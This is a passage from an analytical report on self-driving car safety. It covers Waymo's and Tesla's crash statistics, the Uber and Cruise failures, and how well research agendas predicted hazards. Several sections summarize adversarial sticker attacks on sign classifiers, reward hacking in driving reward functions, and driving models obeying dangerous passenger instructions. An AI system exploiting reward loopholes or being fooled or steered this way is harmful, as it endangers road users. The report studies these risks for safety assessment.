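An empty car also has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that this explains about 42% of the difference in injuries per crash between driverless and human-driven vehicles. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which they deploy have also fallen by 82%. Empty cars therefore make the reduction in injuries look somewhat larger than it is, but they cannot account for the reduction in airbag deployments.

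Showing that a driving system reduces deaths remains the hardest part. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. As a rough check, the human figures in Teoh and colleagues give about 2.2 vehicles involved in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been in about six such crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo could show a statistically significantly lower rate only if it had been in one or none, whoever was at fault. A fleet whose true rate was 80% lower would have about a two-in-three chance of that result, less than the 80% chance researchers usually want before they run a test.

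### What Tesla's figures can support

Nobody can make the same comparison for Tesla. Teoh and colleagues note that companies running driverless cars, apart from Waymo, publish little or no mileage, and Jang's comparison with human drivers ends in 2024, before Tesla's robotaxi service began. Tesla's cars have driven billions of miles with driver assistance, but the crash rate over those miles reflects the software and the driver together. As an invented example, if supervised cars had one serious crash per 5 million miles because of a software error, and drivers caught 49 of every 50 such errors, the same software without drivers would have a serious crash every 100,000 miles.

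The supervised miles can show whether a driver and the software together do better or worse than ordinary driving, provided that Tesla compares similar roads, similar cars and the same kinds of crash. They can also expose rare situations for engineers to work on, but they can't show that the software is ready to drive alone. By the RAND formula, only 3.9 million driverless miles without an injury would be enough to show that the software matches the national injury rate, if Tesla published the miles and where it drove them.

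### One crash and a model driver

A crash rate is little help in judging a single crash that makes the news, so companies compare their car with an imagined human driver in the same position. Waymo did this after its car hit a child in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the 9-year-old girl had left the last of five cars waiting at a stop sign and ran into the street between that car and a stopped SUV. The Waymo was traveling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone.

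Waymo said its car braked to under 6 mph before hitting a child, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Wessling, 2026, *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child*). For this comparison, the company models a sober driver who is already looking at the hazard. It puts that driver in the car's place at the same speed and calculates the speed on impact if the driver brakes after some time to react.

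If both brake at 7 m/s², the distances are

17 to 6 mph: (7.6² − 2.7²) ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 3.6 m

17 to 14 mph: (7.6² − 6.3²) ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 1.3 m

The model driver starts braking 2.3 meters later, which is 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. The claimed advantage therefore comes from this difference in reaction time, which is plausible for a computer but depends heavily on when the model assumes a person would notice the girl. Wessling noted at the time that outsiders could hardly verify the claim because Waymo had not released its video.

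The comparison also holds the approach speed fixed, which is the main point of dispute. Under the same braking, a car traveling at 15 mph needs about 3.2 meters to stop, so it would have stopped short of the girl if it had started braking at the same distance from her. The real timing would have been slightly different, but a small reduction in speed could have mattered as much as the faster reaction.

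In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA lists other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby, and asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". A model of reaction time cannot determine whether a careful person would have driven more slowly there. The agency opened its preliminary evaluation on January 28. NTSB's preliminary report of March 3 draws on video from the school and the car, but gives no impact speed and does not yet determine the cause.

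### Old miles and new software

The RAND formula assumes that the failure rate, F, stays the same throughout the test, but Waymo keeps changing its software and hardware. Its sixth-generation system, in driverless service since February 2026, has about 42% fewer sensors than the fifth, according to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*. The car in Santa Monica used the fifth. It is unclear how well miles driven with older systems predict the failure rate of the new one.

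Waymo pools data from all versions of its system and rightly points out that recent driving dominates the total. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) quotes a figure of 170.7 million miles driven by the end of 2025, so about a third of Waymo's miles date from the first half of 2026. Researchers have also long pooled several makers' products when studying features such as automatic braking. But a pooled average can hide a bad release if the earlier ones were good.

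A large fleet can test some safety claims anew for each release. At 4 million miles a week, a release that lasts four weeks covers 16 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark, and Waymo at its usual rate would have about 11. If a release doubled Waymo's rate, the company would probably notice within the month. Human drivers would have only about 3 serious-injury crashes over the same distance, so even a month with none is barely enough to show that the release does better. They would have about 0.35 fatal crashes, so a month with none is almost no evidence that the release does better on those.

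Some new faults never appear in these counts. The August 2025 update that caused cars to pass stopped school buses, for example, led to no known collisions.

Miles driven by earlier versions should therefore count in part. How much depends on how similar the new version is and where it drives, and judging this requires engineering evidence as well as statistics. The same applies when a service expands to new places or conditions. A good record on Phoenix streets is some evidence of safety on streets in Dallas, rather less of safety on freeways, and very little of safety in snow.

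### What the warnings got right

Kalra and Paddock were right that deployment would come before convincing evidence of safety. Waymo had been selling rides for about three years before its researchers had enough miles for a convincing result on injuries, and the result on deaths is still open at the end of 2026. The injury evidence came sooner than their headline figures might have suggested, because Waymo's safety advantage was much larger than the 20% in their examples. This doesn't count against their method, since they had shown that the required distance falls as the advantage grows.

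They thought automated cars might do better than people, though worse in some conditions, and did not predict a bad record. The accident figures from Banerjee and colleagues could easily have led readers to expect something much worse, though the paper also reported that most companies were improving. The other agendas described ways automated cars could fail but seldom estimated how often, so a reader who treated a long list of hazards as a forecast of the crash rate would have been too pessimistic about Waymo.

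It is harder to say whether that reader would have been wrong about the whole industry, because the long record comes from the company that survived. Uber and Cruise both shut down their programs after serious crashes, and Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for Cruise because they had no mileage for it.

Kalra and Paddock get a foresight grade of 3 for their warning about the limits of road testing, which is central to their report. A strict reader would give them a 2 because they described no road scene, but they gave the number of miles, confidence level and fleet size, which anyone can check against what happened. Koopman and Wagner get a 2 for explaining in the same year why testing whole vehicles would not be enough. Kalra and Paddock get a 1 on whether evidence still holds after a software update. They expected the technology to change quickly and wrote that confirming each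 improvement would take many millions of miles, but their formula does not account for a car that changes during the test.

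## Warned-of hazards that have rarely caused recorded failures

Four of the hazards that got the most attention from researchers and journalists barely appear in the crash record: stickers that make a car misread a road sign, software that exploits a loophole in its own objective (reward hacking), a car that experiments dangerously while it learns (unsafe exploration), and a car that has to choose whom to hit. No agency seems to publish recalls or crashes sorted by causes like these, but none of the four is a stated cause in the recalls and federal investigations discussed so far.

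| Hazard | Recalls and investigations that blame it | Closest recorded event |
|---|---|---|
| Altered road signs | None known | A Tesla braked for a stop sign pictured on a billboard |
| Reward hacking | None known | A maker programmed its cars to roll through stop signs |
| Unsafe exploration | None known | None known |
| Choice between victims | None known | Cruise's left turn in June 2022 |

A hazard can be missing from the record because people overrated it, because developers avoided the design that would have produced it, because defenses worked, or because it cannot be identified from the reports. The warning was a false alarm only in the first case. For example, a warning about cars that learn by trial and error in traffic is untested if no such cars are on the road.

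### Altered road signs

In the best-known study of altered signs, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (online 2017, conference 2018) put black and white graffiti-like stickers on a real stop sign. They photographed it from various distances and angles, then filmed it from a moving car. Their network misclassified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all of the photographs and 84.8% of the video frames.

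They had trained this network themselves and had full access to it, and they did not test a production car. The network also received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car has to find the sign in a whole street scene. Lu and colleagues replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that networks that locate signs within a whole scene resisted such signs, but Eykholt's group soon extended its attack to one of these networks.

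*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues examined how general such results are by trying published attacks on four recent car models from best-selling brands. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. The car displayed the right sign every time in 28 combinations and failed to every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same model. The attacks therefore succeeded 6.7% of the time, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

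Three runs are too few to judge any one combination. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three runs about 6% of the time. The 84 failures together are much stronger evidence that the attacks don't carry over well to production cars. But Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph and checked what the car displayed, so their test doesn't show whether a car would have driven through a junction.

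The researchers think memory may explain why many of the attacks failed. Three of the four models kept a sign in memory until the car had passed it, even when the researchers hid it for a minute. An attack can hide a sign from such a car only if it works at every moment of the approach. If it has a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments, it succeeds throughout only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one model they fooled had it, and no attack worked on the one model without it. Memory also makes a car more vulnerable to fake signs, since a single false reading persists. The announcement from UC Irvine (2025), where most of the researchers work, emphasized that cheap attacks can make signs disappear or appear, which gives a more alarming impression than the results do.

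Fooling one component may not affect the car's driving. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made the perception system miss objects more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system. It also cites road-surface patches that made a lane-centering system steer the car out of its lane before a driver could react.

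The other explanation is that hardly anyone wants to alter signs to fool a car's network. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argued that a saboteur could instead knock a stop sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow down. The paper also warned that defenses can make a network worse at reading ordinary images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hardened network misses 2 more of every 1,000 ordinary signs but correctly reads 500 more of every 1,000 altered ones. It makes fewer errors overall only if more than about one sign in 250 is altered. In a real comparison that the paper reproduces, the hardened model is justified only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

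Adversarial attacks on automated cars have so far been much rarer than the warnings suggested. In 2019 a head of research at the security company McAfee knew of no such attack outside research, according to ACS's *How to hack a self driving car*, and no later case seems to be public. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks on all kinds of learned systems. Some were tests by academics with no malicious intent, so it was unclear who would want to carry out such attacks in earnest.

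Cars that read road signs have been in use for years, and methods of attacking them through signs are public, but people have apparently not used those methods. This has been a fair test of whether people would carry out such attacks, and on that point the warning looks overrated so far. The warning was correct about neural networks, and at least one recent production model was vulnerable. Even a long period without attacks is weak reassurance, because the rate of deliberate attacks can change as soon as one person decides to start.

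A car can also make the same mistake without an attacker. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a reported case in which Tesla's Autopilot braked for a stop sign on a roadside billboard.

### What crash reports could reveal

Federal crash data could miss an attack that uses stickers to alter a stop sign. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) counts an event as a crash only if a physical impact causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car that ran the altered sign without hitting anything would not count. If the car did hit something, the company would have to report the crash, but the report could identify the attack only if someone had noticed the stickers.

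The order is narrower for driver assistance, covering only crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticized the order for dropping some earlier requirements and doing little about underreporting. NHTSA calls these crash reports a primary source of information on potential defects, though it can also investigate incidents without a crash.

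Robotaxis record what their cameras see, and investigators examine serious crashes, so a series of crashes caused by altered signs would probably have been discovered. But a few near misses could easily have gone unnoticed, especially in privately owned cars.

### Loopholes and experiments

Unsafe exploration, and reward hacking in its usual form, require reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Most end-to-end driving systems instead learn by imitating recordings of human drivers, according to *DriveZero* (2026). No company is known to let its cars experiment in traffic. Unsafe exploration has therefore had no opportunity to cause a crash, so the lack of recorded crashes isn't evidence against the warning. Companies would probably have avoided such experiments without the warning, because letting untrained software learn from its own collisions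 on public streets would obviously be dangerous, as well as slow and expensive.

Reward hacking is a more realistic worry, because researchers who used reinforcement learning for driving often wrote poor reward functions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications. For nine of them, it was possible to compare the score of a car that stays parked with that of a car that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score.

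It is easy to make this mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car earns 1 point per kilometer and loses 10 points for a crash. On a 50 km trip, crashing halfway scores

25 − 10 = 15 points

while staying parked scores 0. A penalty of 100 points would correct this comparison, but the reward would still favor driving over staying parked for any car that crashes less than once every 100 km. American drivers have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, by the figures in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), or one every 770,000 km. To hold the car to that standard, the penalty would have to be about 770,000 points.

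None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Designers have a reason to be lenient, since a heavy penalty for crashing can teach an unskilled learner never to move, but they could raise the penalty as the driving improves.

Knox and colleagues did not find blatantly catastrophic loopholes in what the cars had learned. They suspect that the designers had already caught such loopholes, because all eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. This process offers some protection, but it catches only the bad behavior that appears during testing.

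Researchers still have to look for loopholes. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two in a standard score for planned paths. The score checks where the car would be after three and five seconds, so a model could plan something implausible in between. It also counts only the best match among up to three paths rated by people, so a model could overfit to whichever is easiest. The researchers closed both in their training reward by checking the car's position every second and combining the rated paths. A company that did the same before releasing its software would have nothing to report to NHTSA, so outsiders can't count the loopholes that testing has caught.

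Whether reward hacking has caused failures depends partly on its definition. As Knox and colleagues point out, a planner's cost function is a reward with its sign reversed. Waymo's badly ranked goals in the school bus case were therefore a related design error, though the filing contains no evidence that the software had learned to exploit them. Software can also break the law by design. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites the recall of a system that its maker had programmed to roll through stops at up to 5.6 mph.

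### Choosing whom to hit

In the usual version of the moral dilemma, a car's brakes have failed and it must hit one group of people or another. The Moral Machine, an online experiment by MIT researchers, had collected about 40 million answers to such dilemmas by 2018.

A car faces a choice between victims only if its software has detected both groups, predicted that the car will hit one of them whatever it does, and kept enough control to choose which. The software did not meet these conditions in the Uber and Cruise pedestrian crashes, because Uber's mispredicted one woman's path and Cruise's lost track of the other woman. A car that has time to choose between victims usually also has time to brake, which reduces the danger to both groups.

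Cruise's left turn is the closest recorded case to a dilemma. The software chose the lesser of two risks, but it compared possible crashes, not the people in them. Such dilemmas were probably overrated as a cause of crashes. We can't rule out that one has occurred, because crash reports describe what a car did but seldom which alternatives its planner considered, so a deliberate choice between two people could look like an ordinary swerve.

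Planners deal with a milder version all the time. A car that gives a cyclist more room moves closer to oncoming traffic, so its settings divide a small risk between the cyclist and other drivers. Any effect on who gets hurt would appear only over many millions of miles.

### Cones, eggs and defeat devices

People did interfere with driverless cars, but with much simpler tools. In July 2023, members of Safe Street Rebel, a group of anonymous anti-car activists in San Francisco, put traffic cones on the hoods of robotaxis. KQED describes a car that turned on its flashing lights and stayed put. Fortune (2023) reported that the group was protesting ahead of a state vote on letting Cruise and Waymo operate around the clock throughout the city. The night Mission Local (2023) went along, the activists stopped a car from each company within 45 minutes. In their experience, company staff could arrive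 to free a car in as little as ten minutes.

Police in Denver suspect one man of about 30 incidents since Waymo began service there in September 2026, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the man pulls up in front of a Waymo, boxes it in with cones and throws eggs at it. Waymo puts the cost at roughly $2,000. The district attorney's office has not brought charges because it saw no damage. According to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026), the man's car belongs to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service. That ownership suggests a motive but doesn't establish one.

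Other attacks have been more serious. Tangermann mentions fires and slashed tires, and *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports vandalism that left a passenger helpless and in grave danger. A robotaxi's passenger can't drive away from an attack as a human driver might.

Activists can stop a car with a cone because the car is cautious, which makes the problem hard to fix. California barred Waymo from its freeways for driving between cones, so the company can hardly teach its cars to ignore them. A car that responds to cones more reliably is also easier to trap. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* gets a foresight grade of 1 for this kind of interference. It argued that crude sabotage was the more likely threat, but its example was sabotage of a stop sign, whereas the activists exploited the car's readiness to stop. Stopping a car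 with a cone is not a crash under NHTSA's definition, so the public knows about these incidents mainly from reporters and the police.

Some drivers tamper with their own cars' safety features. In June 2018, NHTSA told the seller of the Autopilot Buddy, an accessory that suppressed Tesla's reminders to hold the wheel, to stop selling it in the United States. Nobody seems to have published a count of crashes involving such devices, and some may go unrecorded because a driver can remove the device before the police arrive.

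### Newer models and older concerns

Reinforcement learning is returning to driving. A car trained only to imitate people can make a small error, end up in a situation missing from the recordings, and then make larger errors. *DriveZero* describes a system that learns by trial and error in simulation and then uses the resulting drives to teach a camera-only planner. This keeps the dangerous experiments in the simulator, but the planner could still learn a loophole that the system found there. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) warns that a single reward can misrepresent goals as different as safety, comfort and legality, and calls for limits on exploration and on badly specified rewards.

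Researchers are also building vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into driving commands, often with a written explanation. Printed patches "remain a major concern" for driving models that use language, according to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026). *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares several designs in a simulator, and *ReasonBreak* (2026) looks for weaknesses in Alpamayo, a driving model that reasons before it acts. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that attacks on research models may not work on production cars. But a single network has no separate list of signs that engineers could add a memory to, so it may lose some of the protection that such a memory provides by accident. On the other hand, it may use context better and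 stop at a busy junction whatever the sign looks like. There isn't enough evidence yet to tell which effect is larger.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) warns that a car might obey a passenger's instruction to reverse without properly checking what is behind it. The paper drafts a safety case for SimLingo, a research model, arguing that it rejects dangerous instructions and carries out safe ones in situations such as overtaking, turning around and reversing. SimLingo runs in a simulator, so this work can't show how often a car on the road would obey a dangerous instruction. Altered signs are probably absent from the crash record partly because few people have both the skill and the motive to attack cars that way. That wouldn't prevent dangerous instructions, which take little skill to give and may come from passengers who mean no harm.

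## Safety culture, disclosure and marketing

Investigators blamed management for much of what went wrong at Uber and Cruise, but none of the twelve warnings drawn from the agendas concerns how the companies running the cars are managed. Researchers wrote much less about this than about altered road signs, which nobody is known to have used against a car in traffic.

### Why investigators look at the company

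The NTSB investigates crashes to prevent future ones, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Its investigators therefore look beyond the faulty component. Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, a fault an engineer can correct. But people at Uber had also decided to test the software on public roads with that limitation, switch off the Volvo's own emergency braking, and rely on one person to catch mistakes. If nobody examines how a company makes such decisions, a different fault can reach the road in the same way.

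Researchers in system safety had been making this argument for decades. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and too quickly for anyone to intervene. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle's booster seals because shuttles kept returning safely. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

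Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner studied the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its maker had removed the hardware interlocks used in an earlier model and relied on software instead. Uber made a similar choice when it disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a problem of control. Managers and regulators, as well as machines, have to keep a system within safe limits, and they need accurate reports to do it.

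Perrow thinks good management can't remove the risk from some systems, while Leveson thinks better controls usually can. The San Francisco power cut, when cars that were each acting cautiously overloaded the staff they shared, looks like the kind of accident Perrow describes. The Tempe crash fits Leveson's view better, because jaywalking was a familiar hazard and Uber had removed or neglected the controls that might have dealt with it.

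### What the NTSB found at Uber

Besides the operator's distraction, the NTSB listed three factors in the Tempe crash: poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It attributed all three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". A safety culture consists of the shared values and habits that shape how an organization manages safety. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

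NTSB based its criticism of Uber's safety culture on specific facts that anyone with access could have checked before the crash. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or formal safety plan. The head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety. Uber's policy was to test operators for drugs, but it never tested the operator involved in the crash, even afterward.

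Uber also had warnings about operators' phone use. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, fired nine and retrained nine. For comparison, the Tempe center employed 254 operators. The true number of violators was probably higher, because supervisors usually watched the cabin recordings only after somebody reported a problem.

Regular checks would have been cheap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator watches a phone on one shift in five. A supervisor who reviews one randomly chosen shift a week has an 89% chance of discovering this within ten weeks:

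1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Investigators who look for a weak safety culture after a fatal crash will usually find one. The NTSB did not examine Uber's competitors in the same detail, so its report can't show how much the lack of a safety plan added to the danger of Uber's testing. The case against Uber is stronger on supervision, because that failure led directly to the operator streaming a television show on a phone.

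Uber faced few formal sanctions. Arizona suspended its testing eight days after the crash, and in 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. Uber later created an independent safety department and put two people back in each car. It planned to have a full safety management system by 2024, but sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, before then.

The NTSB also blamed Arizona's weak oversight and criticized NHTSA for making developers' safety self-assessments voluntary and not evaluating them. By November 2019, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require these assessments and evaluate them. Both recommendations were still open in July 2026, according to BTW Media.

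### Macrae's five sources of risk

In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) used the Uber case to develop a more general scheme. Macrae labeled every relevant factor in 48 documents: 18 from the NTSB investigation, seven from Uber and 23 press reports. Macrae then compared the labels and grouped them into broader patterns until the patterns accounted for the whole case. This produced 24 patterns in five domains.

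| Domain | Where the risk comes from | Example at Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the parts depend on one another | A wrong label spoiled the prediction, which delayed the braking |
| Organizational | Gaps in management, supervision and regulation | One operator per car instead of two |
| Technological | What the machine can and cannot do | No independent emergency braking |
| Epistemic | What the company fails to learn | Some near misses reportedly waited days for review |
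| Cultural | What people value and feel able to say | Staff reportedly could not halt testing |

Macrae mainly adds links between domains to a technical list of faults. An engineer would record the one-second delay before emergency braking in Uber's software as a design error, but Macrae connects it to reports that Uber wanted to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018 and had set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. Uber reportedly restricted emergency braking a few days after setting that target. Its desire for more autonomous miles also reportedly contributed to the switch to one operator. Removing the one-second delay would have left these pressures in place.

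Macrae calls the scheme provisional because it comes from a single crash. Much of the evidence for the cultural patterns comes from press reports that relied on company insiders. The braking delay appears under four of the 24 patterns, so the total overstates the number of separate causes. Macrae labeled the documents with Perrow's and Vaughan's theories in mind, so the results' resemblance to those theories only weakly confirms them.

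### What Cruise told regulators

Early news reports of the October 2023 crash left out the human driver who had hit the pedestrian first, and Cruise's leaders became preoccupied with correcting those reports. By the next morning, more than 100 employees had information that the robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, investigated what the company then disclosed. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, says the company treated different audiences very differently.

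| Audience | What Cruise disclosed on October 3 | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video call with connection problems, then the full video that afternoon | A written account of the dragging on November 3 |
| California DMV | A video call; nobody could establish which video it showed | The full video ten days later |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging | – |
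| Reporters | A video that ended before the robotaxi's impact | No correction from Cruise |

Cruise's staff had planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". When the connection failed, they did not describe the dragging to NHTSA or the DMV. Several employees who gave the briefings had not watched the full video.

The written reports are harder to excuse. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal, who later said he had not known about the dragging at the time, drafted the first report, and nobody discussed whether to include the dragging. Company policy required approval from a deputy general counsel, who, the law firm found, had recognized the significance of the dragging before the NHTSA meeting that morning. The paralegal filed the ten-day report without a lawyer's review, and it stated that there were no updates.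 Cruise included the dragging only in the 30-day report, after General Motors urged it to.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, saying it had learned of the car's second movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel called this a "self-inflicted wound". The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but it did not conclude from the evidence that employees had set out to deceive them. In Cruise's favor, it sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before filing the incomplete report.

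The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. But its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. Cruise accepted the firm's conclusions, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

Federal prosecutors took a harsher view than the law firm. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*), Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024). Because of the agreement, no court tested the evidence of intent, and a company may admit to a charge partly to avoid a trial. Still, the admission is hard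 to reconcile with the law firm's reading.

Cruise also paid $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA, in which it acknowledged amending four crash reports to add missing details about the driving system's role. California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise had first offered the commission $75,000, when it faced a possible fine of $1.5 million, Fortune (2024) reported.

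The three penalties total about $2.1 million, or roughly 0.02% of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permit and the trust of regulators hurt Cruise far more. It suspended driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its workforce, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash and its aftermath were probably only part of the reason.

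### Tesla's product names and hidden crash details

Tesla's disputes concern what it tells customers and the public. In its Tempe report, the NTSB noted that names such as Autopilot, ProPilot (Nissan) and Pilot Assist (Volvo) can add to confusion about what a car can do. It cited an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey by Eric Teoh, in which 48% of respondents thought taking their hands off the wheel would be safe while using a system called "Autopilot". No more than a third thought this about any of the other four names. The survey measured beliefs, so it can't show how many crashes the name has caused.

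In 2022 the California DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the names were deceptive. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the department gave the company time to change its marketing first. Tesla replied that no customer had come forward with a complaint. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and it did not impose the suspension. Tesla had already added the word "Supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving.

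Tesla also keeps most details of its driver-assistance crashes from the public. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) found that the company had blacked out the crash description in 99.9% of its reports to NHTSA. It also withholds the software version and whether the car was on a road where the system was meant to operate. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their crash descriptions. Tesla files about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, which Lambert thinks may simply reflect how far people drive with its systems.

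Tesla claims these details as confidential business information. NHTSA still receives them, so this differs from what Cruise did, and a rival might learn something from them. But outsiders need the software versions to check whether an update made crashes more common, and the descriptions to match a crash to one of the mechanisms researchers warned about. Lambert has had to identify fatal crashes by comparing the time, city and vehicle in the reports with local news.

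### What an internal safety board does

Companies can point to their own safeguards, including voluntary recalls, published safety frameworks and internal safety boards. Waymo's recall filings give outsiders a rare view of such a board. In the school bus case, the board decided on a recall two weeks after every car had the corrected software and eight days after NHTSA asked whether the company would file one. Similarly, the fleet had new software to address collisions with chains and gates by the end of 2024, and the recall followed in 2025.

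The flood recall was faster. Waymo filed it within about three weeks, before it had a final remedy.

These chronologies suggest that Waymo's engineers can change the cars without waiting for the board to decide whether a problem is legally a safety defect. This is to the company's credit, because fixing the cars quickly protects people sooner than filing quickly does. The chronologies also give outsiders dates to check, which Cruise's first two reports did not. But Waymo files a chronology only when it recalls something. Outsiders cannot count the problems for which the board decided against a recall, or tell whether Waymo would have recalled the school bus software if NHTSA had not asked.

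Published frameworks are weaker evidence. Waymo described its safety methods in 2020 and its approach to safety cases in 2023. Cruise also published a safety report, in November 2022, and General Motors told investors that safety would be the "gating metric" for Cruise's expansion. Cruise had a written plan for handling serious incidents, but at least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff abandoned it on the night of the crash, eleven months after the safety report, because it required too much manual work.

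### Who had seen this coming

The machine learning agendas largely missed organizational causes, such as the lack of a safety manager, because they set out problems for people who train models. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the designer goes wrong, which leaves no obvious place for an executive's decision to halve the crew of a test car. Varshney came closest, by including audits and training among the ways to make a system safer. The omission mattered little to readers studying algorithms, but it was a serious gap for anyone using these papers to predict how people would get hurt.

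The management part of ISO 26262, the car industry's own safety standard, has required companies to maintain a safety culture since the first edition in 2011. The engineers who criticized the standard concentrated on its software requirements, perhaps because they took good management for granted. That assumption was reasonable for an established car maker but not for a ride-hailing company that had been building self-driving cars for three years.

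The grades below cover the organizational failures behind the Tempe crash. The system-safety books and ISO 26262 predate the agendas, so their grades show what was already known when the agendas appeared.

| Community | Best text before March 2018 | Grade | Place in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| System safety | Vaughan, 1996; Leveson, 2011 | 2 | Central |
| Industry and standards | ISO 26262, 2011 | 1 | One requirement among many |
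| Machine learning safety | Varshney, January 2016 | 1 | In passing |
| Safety engineering agendas | None | 0 | – |
| Human factors agendas | None; Casner, Hutchins and Norman wrote about the driver | 0 | – |

System safety falls short of a 3 because none of these books describes a company testing cars on public roads. Vaughan also gets a 2 on Cruise's incomplete disclosures because she explains how large organizations divide up information in ways that can leave the people making a decision without it. Cruise's chief legal officer went into briefings with officials without knowing about the dragging. Tesla's product names get no grade because Autopilot was on sale before the first of the agendas appeared.

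## What the record says about forecasting AI hazards

An agenda can describe one failure well and miss the next, and a long enough list of hazards will match almost any failure. To judge the agendas as forecasts, we need to consider all the foresight grades together, along with the warnings that did not come true.

### The grades in one table

The scale runs from 0, for a problem the texts do not mention, to 3, for a concrete scenario on the road. A dash means no grade rather than a 0. The rows follow the order of the earlier sections, and the last column covers RAND's report on test miles and the system-safety books that predate the agendas.

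| Problem that came about | Safety engineering | Machine learning | Human factors | Industry and standards | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
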